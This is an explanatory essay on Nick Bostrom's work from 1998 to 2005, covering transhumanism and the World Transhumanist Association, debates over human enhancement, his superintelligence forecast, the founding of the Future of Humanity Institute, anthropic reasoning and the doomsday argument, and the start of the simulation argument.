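# Nick Bostrom's work from 1998 to 2005, before the Future of Humanity Institute

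## Transhumanism and the road to Oxford

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who writes about the long-term future of humanity and how it could go wrong. He published many of his best-known ideas between 1998, when he was a doctoral student in London, and November 2005, when he opened his own research institute at Oxford. His doctoral thesis, which became the book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), concerns evidence that exists only because there is someone to observe it. In "Existential Risks" (2002), he gave a name to disasters that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. In 2003 he published a paper on the chance that we live in a computer simulation and another, "Astronomical Waste", on what humanity loses by delaying the development of its technology.

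During the same years Bostrom was an organizer and spokesman of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The movement matters to his philosophy because its members had long discussed the technologies he takes seriously in his papers. These include molecular nanotechnology (machines that build objects to atomic specification), uploading (the transfer of a human mind to a computer) and superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field).

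### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Scientists speculated about redesigning the human organism as early as the 1920s, but the organized transhumanist movement is much younger. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Morrow had coined "extropy" as an opposite of entropy, the tendency towards disorder. Max More also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the institute's email list probably mattered more than its conferences, and that many people first met transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. The list's regulars included the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson. The early Extropians leaned clearly libertarian. More's principles included "spontaneous order",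 which he later replaced with "open society", a principle opposed to authoritarian control.

Bostrom had joined the Extropians' list in the 1990s, and he looked there for recruits to the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which he founded with David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Bostrom (1998) announced the WTA on 2 February 1998, in a post headed *Announcement*. Its aim was to turn transhumanism "into a mainstream academic discipline", and its mission statement promised to make the public aware of the benefits "but also the risks" of the relevant technologies. Membership would be free, and Bostrom needed volunteers to work on the web pages and draw a logo. Bostrom (1998) reported in *WTA Update 2* that the association had 275 members by October, up from 120 in late May. He advised the academics among them to mention the word "transhumanism"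 in coffee-room conversations.

The WTA differed from the Extropy Institute first in its politics. Bostrom and Pearce wanted a home for transhumanists across the political spectrum, and the Transhumanist Declaration, one of the two founding documents, disclaims support for any party, politician or platform. James Hughes, later the association's secretary, argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in which the state regulates new technologies for safety and makes sure everybody can have them, a position far from More's early principles. Second, Bostrom recalls wanting a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. The Declaration also describes two possible tragedies. Humanity could lose the benefits of technology through fear and needless prohibition, or intelligent life could go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced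 technology.

The association's *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, was part of the academic plan. Its first volume included a paper by the roboticist Hans Moravec on the computing power of the brain, and its ninth, in 2002, included Bostrom's *Existential Risks*. The journal that published the paper introducing his most influential concept therefore belonged to an association he had helped to found, whereas his two 2003 papers appeared in established philosophy journals, *Philosophical Quarterly* and *Utilitas*. As Bostrom complained in *Existential Risks*, there was still surprisingly little systematic work on human extinction.

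### The dispute over enhancement

The other founding document was the *Transhumanist FAQ*. Its second version (Bostrom, 2003) presents transhumanism as an extension of humanism, which already tries to improve people through education and culture. Bostrom argues that people's value comes from their aspirations, their experiences and the kinds of lives they lead, and that none of these depends on the human shape or the details of present human biology. He therefore sees no reason in principle to use only methods that leave the body unchanged. Some people might in time become posthuman, with capacities so far beyond those of present humans that we would no longer clearly count them as human. They might live indefinitely, think thoughts that no present brain can hold, and control their own moods. Others could decline, and transhumanists would have to respect that choice too.

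Bostrom would encourage enhancements with net benefits and play down those that only change people's relative standing. Health, cognitive ability and emotional well-being are good for the person who has them, whatever other people have. Height is mostly a positional good. It helps a person compete at the expense of shorter people, and if everybody grew by ten centimetres, hardly anyone would gain.

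Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, was the most prominent opponent. He held that human nature is a gift we should respect, and that trying to make a man into more than a man might degrade him, as turning him into a cockroach would. He thought technical mastery over our own nature would end in a drugged and mediocre contentment like that in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He also gave weight to disgust, which he did not consider an argument but thought in crucial cases expressed a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words.

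Bostrom (2005) replies in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that our own nature is a source of murder, rape and genocide. The fact that something is natural therefore does not show that we ought to keep it. He adds that the people in Huxley's novel are not posthumans, since their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and conditioned them not to want independence of mind. He argues that the remedy is to defend individual choice against any would-be controller.

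This refutes Kass's claim that dehumanization is inevitable, for which he gave little evidence. That still leaves his fear that people would lose the meanings they find in the life cycle, sex, eating and work. People's free choices could erode those meanings even without a dictator. Bostrom partly concedes this point, saying that transhumanists should perhaps learn to be more sensitive to the erosion of subtle values.

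The political scientist Francis Fukuyama objected on political grounds. He argued that liberal democracy rests on the belief that all humans share some essence, which he called "Factor X", that entitles them to equal rights whatever their differences. If some people altered that essence, equal rights would lose their basis. When *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals in 2004 to name the idea most dangerous to human welfare, Fukuyama chose transhumanism.

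Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, divides the argument into three premises: there is a unique human essence; only those who have it possess intrinsic value and deserve equal rights; and enhancement would remove it. He doubts the first, since the human gene pool is always changing, but relies mainly on objections to the other two. If the essence is something narrowly biological, the second premise fails, because we would not deny moral status to a conscious, morally capable visitor from space merely for lacking human biology. If the essence is the capacity for moral agency, the third premise fails, because a better memory and a longer healthy life do not take away anyone's moral agency.

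This is hard to answer as a reply to an argument about essences, but Fukuyama's fear was partly a forecast of how people would treat one another, and there Bostrom has to appeal to history. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white peoples, and nobody else had to lose it in exchange. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the excluded groups could show that they had the same capacities as everyone else, whereas posthumans would by definition have different ones. His better evidence is that people of very unequal strength and intelligence already live together peacefully under one law.

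He uses the same evidence against the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who wanted to make inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity because posthumans and ordinary humans might try to exterminate each other. Bostrom observes that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already gang up and enslave the shortest tenth, but they do not. He adds that enhanced and unenhanced people would probably form overlapping ranges rather than two camps. The comparison works for moderate differences, but he drops it for a single being or small group able to take over the planet. In that case he asks for precaution, and says that whoever builds a superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that launching it is safer than the alternative.

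The philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas also objected to the power that parents would gain. Jonas thought the living would bind the unborn to their plans, and Habermas thought that merely knowing one had been designed could narrow a person's sense of freedom. Bostrom answers that a child whose parents chose her genes has as much choice in life as one whose genes came by chance, and more if the changes widened her abilities. He also notes that critics in the 1970s predicted severe psychological harm to children who learned they had been conceived by in vitro fertilization, but the harm did not occur.

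### The charge of eugenics

Parental choice of genes raises the oldest suspicion about transhumanism, that it is a form of eugenics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres renewed it in 2024 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They coined the acronym for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley. The T stands for transhumanism. Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs drive much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, and that they grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They say the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build such systems, behind talk of safety and benefit to humanity.

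There is some support for tracing transhumanism back to eugenics. In the FAQ, Bostrom credits the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In his history of the movement, Bostrom introduces Huxley by mentioning UNESCO and the World Wildlife Fund but not the Eugenics Society.

Bostrom had addressed the charge of eugenics well before 2024. In the FAQ, he condemns the forced sterilizations of the years before the Second World War, rejects the assumptions about race and class behind them, and notes that selective breeding would have been far too slow to work anyway. He holds that parents should decide whether and how to have children. He thinks one can argue that parents have a moral duty to use safe and effective genetic methods to have a healthy child, as they have a duty to get medical care for a sick one, but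 he would leave this to their conscience. The law should intervene only in extreme cases, such as when a parent's genetic change would clearly harm the child. States may subsidize genetic counselling and therapy, though he acknowledges that some disability activists would call such policies eugenic.

The break with the old eugenics is therefore real on compulsion and race, but the aim of producing children with better inherited traits remains, as does a limited role for the state. Whether this should still be called eugenics depends on whether one thinks eugenics was wrong only because it was coercive, or also because it ranked human traits. The rest of the charge, about the attitudes of people who now build AI, requires evidence about those people, which an intellectual forerunner's membership in the Eugenics Society does not provide. Ozy Brennan's reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions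 whether the label "TESCREAL" is informative at all.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures, with the word in quotation marks, among the ways humanity might survive but never reach a posthuman stage. He writes that an advanced civilization may need enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated. Over a long time, he suggests, this selection might produce a more fertile and less intelligent species, which was a standard fear of the early eugenicists.

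Bostrom then gives three reasons for setting this concern aside. First, IQ scores rose steeply over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), though he notes that nobody had settled whether the rise reflects real gains in important intellectual functions. Second, genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. Third, natural selection in humans is so slow that other developments will make the question moot first. The third reason is the strongest and would be enough alone. In the second, he answers the eugenicists' fear by appealing to genetic enhancement, which is the sort of continuity with eugenics that critics have in mind. Bostrom proposes no policy on births, and he rates this whole class of outcomes as much less probable than sudden extinction.

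### A forecast of superintelligence

The claim that other technologies would overtake evolution depended on how soon they would arrive. Bostrom had made a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that machine intelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

He started with hardware. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. The product is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. This is an upper estimate because many neurons duplicate one another's work. His lower estimate, 10¹⁴, came from Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

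The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The lower figure was about six doublings away and the upper one about sixteen. Assuming that speed doubled every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom expected machines to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

The software half of his case was weaker. He thought researchers could copy the brain's learning rules and let a machine learn from its surroundings as a child does, without understanding the adult brain in detail. As evidence that the cortex is flexible, he cited experiments that rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, which then became sensitive to visual features. He reasoned that if so much of the brain's organization comes from experience, genes need to specify fairly little, and neuroscientists might discover the essentials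 in about fifteen years, by around 2012, though he called this "a wild guess". He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, since AIs would help build better AIs and could copy skills from one to another.

Computers reached the lower hardware estimate on schedule. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, though he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), he had already written more loosely that human-level machine intelligence "might well" come within half a century. In 2008 he added that he had only outlined a case, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below one half. As of the end of 2026, the hardware dates have held up well, since supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, but the decisive advances in software came after 2012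 and from training large networks on human text, not from copying the brain. AI systems now prove famous open theorems but do not yet surpass the best people in practically every field, and superintelligence by 2033 looks far more plausible than it did in 2008.

### London, Yale and Oxford

Bostrom wrote the forecast and launched the WTA while he was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, from 1996 to 2000. He lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002, in the philosophy department and the Institution for Social and Policy Studies. He then held a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford. Bostrom dates it from 2003 to 2005 in his *Curriculum Vitae*, but other biographies have it begin in 2002, which would leave no gap after Yale. In 2005 and 2006 he also held a fellowship at Oxford's James Martin Institute.

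James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with Bostrom as director. The Oxford Martin School, then called the James Martin 21st Century School, funded the institute's establishment in 2005, and its direct funding ended in 2012 (Oxford Martin School, *The Future of Humanity Institute*). The initial term was three years (Sandberg 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*).

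How Bostrom got the money is less certain. The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, reports that the philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom of Martin's plan to fund research on the future, and that Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. Ough also recounts, as institute lore, that Bostrom sat next to Martin at one of Oxford's donor dinners and won him over with talk of existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when, and he insists that there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so the anecdote rests on second-hand accounts.

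On its first web page, put up while the real site was still under construction, the Future of Humanity Institute announced four research programmes:

- **Global catastrophic risks:** the biggest threats to human survival, how probable they are, and whether there are cost-effective ways to reduce them.
- **Maximizing human potential:** the use of science and medicine to improve thinking, healthy lifespan, mood and reproductive choices, and ways to predict whether an intervention would really improve lives.
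- **Ethics and public perception of human enhancement:** how people in different cultures judge such changes, and which biases affect their judgement.
- **The impacts of future technologies and human transformation:** the consequences of artificial intelligence, molecular manufacturing and changes to human nature.

Two of the four continued the WTA's agenda inside a university, and enhancement was the institute's main subject for its first few years, partly because the European Union paid for a project on it. The fourth included a different kind of question, about what we can conclude about the human future from the simulation argument, the doomsday argument and the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life. Bostrom had been working on the doomsday argument, which predicts early extinction from our place in the order of human births, since he was a doctoral student in London.

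## Reasoning from the fact that one exists: Anthropic Bias

Bostrom (2000) opens his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, with an example he later traced to the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. If a biologist catches a hundred fish in a lake and all are at least 20 centimetres long, she cannot conclude that the lake has no smaller fish if her net lets them through. The thesis concerns a similar bias that comes from the observer instead of the net, which Bostrom calls an observation selection effect. The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily, because anyone who asks the question comes from a planet where it happened, however rare that is. Even if we could question every intelligent species in the cosmos, they would all report that intelligent life evolved on their planet, and we would still not know how often it fails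 to appear.

The philosophers Elliott Sober and Peter Milne examined the thesis and approved it on 3 July 2000. Routledge published the book, *Anthropic Bias*, in 2002, in a series of outstanding dissertations edited by the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick. The title alludes to the "anthropic principle", a term the cosmologist Brandon Carter coined in 1974. In the introduction, which also appeared as *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Bostrom counts more than thirty principles with that name. He thinks many of them are confused and even the sound ones are too weak to be useful in science.

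### Observations in a very large universe

Many cosmologists think the universe is infinite, or at least extremely large. In such a universe, random events of almost any kind happen somewhere. For example, black holes emit particles at random, and the particles have a tiny chance of forming a brain that seems to remember reading a thermometer. Bostrom calls such beings freak observers.

Freak observers in a very large universe create a problem for testing theories. The faint radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some freak observers will have the experience of measuring 2.7 even if the rival theory is true. Both theories therefore predict, with near certainty, that somebody observes 2.7, so the fact that somebody does cannot favor either theory. The same reasoning applies to every other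 observation, which would mean that astronomers could never test a theory of a very large universe, although they plainly do.

Bostrom's solution is to use the more specific evidence that *we* observe 2.7. To connect what observers in general see with what I should expect to see, he uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which is that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class, the set of observers with whom one compares oneself. As Bostrom argues in the chapter *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, freak observers are very rare among all observers. Almost everyone who measures the temperature gets 2.7 if it is 2.7, but almost nobody does if it is 3.1. Our measurement is therefore strong evidence for the first theory, which agrees with astronomers' own judgment.

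SSA is a rule for assigning probabilities when one does not know which observer one is. It does not require that anything placed us in the world at random. The best argument for it is how well people do by following it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a hundred prisoners sit in cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten red. Under SSA, each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, and if they all bet on blue, ninety win.

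Critics have noticed a tension between this solution and Bostrom's view of fine-tuning, the apparent fact that slightly different physical constants would have made life impossible. Bostrom considers fine-tuning evidence that there are many universes. The philosopher Roger White objected that other universes do not make *this* universe any more likely to permit life. Bostrom rejects White's more specific description of the evidence, but he insists on the more specific description in the case of the radiation. The two positions are compatible, but only if the relevant evidence is what kind of universe one finds oneself in, rather than a fact about one particular universe.

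### The doomsday argument

The number of prisoners was fixed, but SSA becomes much more controversial when the number of observers is uncertain, as in the doomsday argument. Carter devised this argument but never published it, and the philosopher John Leslie first discussed it in print. Bostrom (1996) introduces it with two urns in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. One urn has ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you do not know which is which. If you draw ball number 7 from one urn, it is almost certainly the urn with ten.

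Human beings, numbered in order of birth, now take the place of the balls. About 60 billion people have lived so far. Suppose for simplicity that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. From what you know about wars, asteroids and new technologies, you give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger 95%. Your birth rank, around 60 billion, is possible under both hypotheses. But if you are a random sample from all humans, the chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion under the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion under the second, a thousand times smaller. The odds in favor of the smaller total therefore rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, and its probability rises from 5% to about 98%.

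The argument multiplies the odds one had from studying the actual dangers, so it bears directly on estimates of extinction risk. It does not by itself show that extinction is likely. Someone who began with a probability of one in 100,000 for the smaller total would end with about 1%.

An obvious objection is that people in earlier centuries could have used the same argument and been wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised it on an email list in June 2000, saying the argument would have predicted the end of the world soon after the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom replied, in a post headed *RE: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, that any probabilistic method misleads people in atypical positions. Nine tenths of all humans will be in the middle 90% by order of birth, so if everyone expects that there will not be hugely more people after them than before, the great majority will be right.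 This answers the objection, and Bostrom rejects several other popular ones in his book, but he still thinks the argument is inconclusive.

### Possible people and the Self-Indication Assumption

The best-known reply adds a second rule, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which my own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Multiplying the 5% by 200 billion and the 95% by 200 trillion makes the odds against the smaller total 19,000 to 1, so its probability falls to about 0.005%. The birth rank then favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand, which brings the odds against it down to 19 to 1 and its probability back to 5%. The two adjustments cancel exactly, whatever numbers one starts with.

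Ken Olum (2000), a physicist at Tufts University, gave SIA its fullest defence in *The Doomsday Argument and the Number of Possible Observers*, which *Philosophical Quarterly* published in 2002. In his main example, taken from Leslie and Bostrom, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By SSA alone, you should be 99% sure of heads, but Olum says you should consider heads and tails equally likely.

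Olum compares two ways an experimenter could fill the rooms. If she draws people at random from a huge pool, being picked makes tails much more likely, and seeing a low room number then brings the probability back to one half. If she had promised you a place however the coin fell, you would learn nothing from being there, and a low number would make heads 99% likely. But she could promise places to at most ten people, since heads fills only ten rooms. In God's experiment everyone is in the same situation, so Olum thinks it must resemble the random draw. To reach the doomsday conclusion, you would have to assume that you were bound to exist while most of your possible successors were not.

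Olum also shows that SIA makes the reference class unimportant. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and makes ten humans if it lands heads, or the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, SSA makes heads 99% likely; if they do not, it stays at 50%. The SSA answer therefore depends on whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to be included, even though you already know you are human. SIA gives 50% in both cases.

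Bostrom replies that only people who exist can regard themselves as a sample of anything, so nobody was drawn from a pool of merely possible people. His stronger objection is the "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, equally good on theoretical grounds. The first implies that the cosmos has a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, since by SIA the second theory is a trillion times more likely. Nobody knows their rank among all observers in the cosmos, so the birth-rank correction cannot be applied.

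Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally probable to begin with. But he suggests that theories may start out less probable the bigger the universe they describe. As an analogy, he imagines a stranger who asks you for a dollar and promises to repay ten tomorrow. If you refuse, and still refuse when the stranger promises ten million, you must think repayment becomes less likely at least as fast as the promised sum grows.

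Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, answer that scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, not theories with less matter in them, and that cosmologists readily accept enormous universes. They then change the story so that both theories describe a universe of the same size, but one has observers a trillion times denser, so Olum's penalty for size no longer helps. The philosopher bets on the crowded universe and loses. Because the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of error, its result can't outweigh a factor of a trillion, so he remains almost certain of his theory and bets again. Penalizing theories for their number of observers instead of their size would undo SIA and bring back the doomsday argument.

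The physicists' reaction seems right to most people, and this is the main reason to doubt SIA. The rule has an even stranger consequence for infinite universes. If an infinite universe has any probability above zero, SIA makes it certain before any astronomical observation. Bostrom had raised this with Robin Hanson in an August 1998 post headed *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*.

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, tried to defend the rule by arguing that the doomsday argument works even for people who don't know their birth rank. The argument could then cancel SIA's effect in the philosopher's case as well. His reason was that a random observer would be less likely to come from our particular region in a bigger universe. In a note in the book website's *Preprint archive*, Bostrom objects that every observer comes from some planet or region,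 so everyone would have the same reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever their evidence.

### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Rejecting SIA leaves nothing to balance SSA. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom shows that the results can be worse than the doomsday argument. In his example, Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent assures them that they can sleep together without worrying, because if Eve conceived, they would be the first two of billions of people, an extraordinary coincidence. The ordinary chance of pregnancy is about one half, but under SSA it is less than one in a billion.

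Adam then finds a way to avoid hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve that, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, they will have a child by a method that cannot fail. The chance of such a deer is normally one in ten thousand. If having a child would lead to two billion descendants, SSA raises that chance to about 99.999%, so Adam can expect a deer to appear. The same kind of resolution lets Eve choose the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

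Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution would be a sign that a deer is coming, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it would not cause the deer to come. Because we exist, we can say that if he had tried the trick, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam did not know that we would exist, so he would have been rational but wrong to expect the deer, like the ten prisoners in red cells.

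This removes the magic, but the advice to Adam is still absurd, and the same problem arises without a biblical setting. In another of Bostrom's cases, Joe is alone in the universe with a quantum device that has a one-in-ten chance of showing a zero. Any other digit will trigger a machine that makes ten thousand copies of him. By SSA, Joe should be about 99.9% sure of a zero, even though he knows the correct physics. Bostrom argues that Joe has extra information about his place in the order of observers, which the physical chances do not include. He still calls such results "deeply counterintuitive" and wants a theory that avoids them. The mathematician Häggström (2022) concludes that SSA and SIA are both appallingly presumptuous, and that we will probably have to accept something unpleasant whatever we choose.

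### Bostrom's repair

Bostrom proposes a solution in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*. He replaces whole observers with observer-moments, which are brief segments of an observer's life. Under what he calls the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if their present moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. A man with amnesia who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should therefore, at any time, assign a probability of two thirds to being in the first room.

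Counting observer-moments instead of observers does not solve the problem by itself. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the new rule to all human observer-moments and concludes that doom will come sooner, perhaps in only about 200 years, because so many people are alive now that humanity accumulates experience much faster than it used to. Bostrom's solution also depends on his claim that different moments may have different reference classes.

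He demonstrates this with a machine that tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates a man with a black beard and a man with a white beard, in separate rooms, and on tails it creates only the black-bearded man. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the light on, and each of his hours counts as one moment. If all the moments belong to the same reference class, the fraction in which a man knows that his beard is black is a quarter on heads and half on tails. A man who sees that his beard is black should then give heads a probability of one third. As in the doomsday argument, the evidence favours the hypothesis with fewer people.

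Suppose instead that the reference class contains only the moments of knowing one's beard is black. Then every moment in the class includes that knowledge, whichever way the coin fell, so the man learns nothing about the coin and stays at one half. Similarly, if our reference class includes people early in history who do not know how many will follow, but excludes people in the distant future who do know, our early position is equally likely on both hypotheses, and the 5% probability does not change. Adam can also exclude his possible descendants, and then his plan to get food without hunting fails. Bostrom reaches these results without using SIA to favor worlds with more observers, since the men in the dark still consider heads and tails equally likely.

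One simple objection to changing classes is that the man already knows in the dark that if his beard is black, the probability of tails is two thirds. When the light comes on and he sees that it is black, it seems he should adopt that number. Bostrom answers that the man has also lost the information that his present moment is one of ignorance. "This moment" now refers to a different moment, so he need not follow the old calculation.

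The reply is ingenious, but it leads the man to accept bets that can lose him money and can't make him any. In the dark, he would pay 67 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on tails, with a refund if his beard is white. Once he sees that his beard is black, he would sell the ticket for 50 cents, losing 17 cents however the coin fell. If his beard is white, he only gets his money back. He still remembers being in the dark, and he could have predicted all of this then.

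### Is the reference class arbitrary?

Bostrom limits the choice of class. The narrowest class would include only moments that feel exactly like one's own. This would block the doomsday argument and the Adam and Eve cases, but bring back the problem of the large universe, because everyone in the class would see 2.7 kelvin on either theory and the measurement would again be useless. The class must therefore include some people who observe something different. At the other extreme, a class of all observer-moments leads back to the serpent's advice. Between these limits, Bostrom asks only that differences between classes be relevant to the problem. He suspects that a subjective element will always remain, as it does in the probabilities people assign before they have any evidence.

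This comparison is fair up to a point, but people who start from different probabilities usually come closer together as they gather evidence. Two people who disagree about the reference class can agree on every fact about nuclear war, asteroids and engineered diseases, and one will still put the probability of early extinction at 5% and the other at 98%. Bostrom excludes the distant future mainly because including it leads to conclusions he finds incredible. He admits that this reason is not conclusive, and that someone who accepts those conclusions can keep the universal class. His theory therefore permits people to reject the doomsday argument but does not require them to.

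The choice of reference class hardly matters under SIA, which is an advantage over using SSA alone, and philosophers were still defending SIA in the 2020s. The statistician Radford Neal (2006) tried to do without reference classes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. His evidence is that someone exists with exactly his memories and experiences. Such a person is usually more likely to exist if there are more people, so his method generally agrees with SSA and SIA combined, and the doomsday argument fails. But if the universe is so large that someone with those memories is certain to exist, his evidence cannot distinguish between theories, a problem it shares with Bostrom's narrowest reference class.

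Bostrom's best defence against the charge of arbitrariness is a test he proposes in the last chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*. Under this test, an argument is more scientifically rigorous if it places fewer restrictions on the reference class. We can infer the temperature of the background radiation from our measurements using almost any class that includes people who measure other values. The doomsday argument requires a class that includes people of the far future who already know how things turned out, and a reasonable person may refuse to include them. The simulation argument, which Bostrom published a year after the book, requires only a weaker principle of indifference.

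## The simulation argument

For a couple of years, Bostrom had tried a rough version of the simulation argument on colleagues during conference coffee breaks. They found it mildly interesting and changed the subject. One evening, while he was a lecturer at Yale, he thought about it on his way to the gym and realized he could make it rigorous. Bostrom (2025) recalls in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that he had the structure by the end of his workout and went to his office to write it up. The argument combines his two main interests at the time, reasoning about which observer one is and forecasting what future technology could do.

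Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level of development survive to become posthuman, which here means having most of the technology that physical law allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations, which are computer simulations of the whole mental history of humankind, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious.
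3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom does not say which of the three possibilities is true. Someone can accept the argument and still deny that we are simulated if they think that civilizations nearly always fail before they become posthuman or nearly always lack interest in simulating their ancestors. But the argument rules out holding both that our descendants have a good chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor-simulations and that we are not simulated, a combination many transhumanists found natural.

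Bostrom wrote *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* in May 2001 and revised it that November. In the abstract of the revised draft, Bostrom (2001) called the expectation that we will become such posthumans a "transhumanist dogma", and in the conclusion he called it naïve. He was criticizing his fellow transhumanists, and he listed the *Transhumanist FAQ* among the works that expected posthuman technology within the century. By the time he published the paper in April 2003, he had changed "dogma" in the abstract to "belief".

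### What it would take to simulate history

The argument's first premise is that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Bostrom assumes only that copying a human brain's computations in enough detail, for example down to individual synapses, would produce experiences, not that every machine that behaves like a person has them. He does not argue for this premise, so a reader who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can reject the argument here.

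The second premise concerns computing power. The engineer Eric Drexler had outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second, and Robert Bradbury had roughly estimated 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Bostrom uses Bradbury's figure, which assumes only design principles we already understand. He takes his range for the brain, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, from his 1998 forecast.

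About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and a year has about 30 million seconds. That makes 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life, which would take between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations to simulate. Bostrom's published estimate was 10³³ to 10³⁶, about ten times too low. The figures in his draft were even lower because he had also counted only 3 million seconds in a year. He corrected the number of seconds before publication but not the other error.

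The argument still holds despite this. Bostrom wrote that a planet-sized computer could simulate all of human history by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. The correct figure is at most about fifteen millionths, so the computer could still simulate about 67,000 complete histories every second.

This estimate covers only the brains, not their surroundings. Bostrom considers it obviously infeasible to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level, unless someone discovers radically new physics, but he thinks the simulators would not need to. They could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody used a microscope. If a simulated person noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

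### The fraction of people who are simulated

The formula at the centre of the paper uses four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or at least have some members with the interest and the resources.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.
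- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.

For every human-level civilization there are, on average, H people who are not simulated. There are also f_P × f_I × N_I ancestor-simulations, each with H people in it. The fraction of people who are simulated, f_sim, is the number of simulated people divided by the total, and H cancels:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

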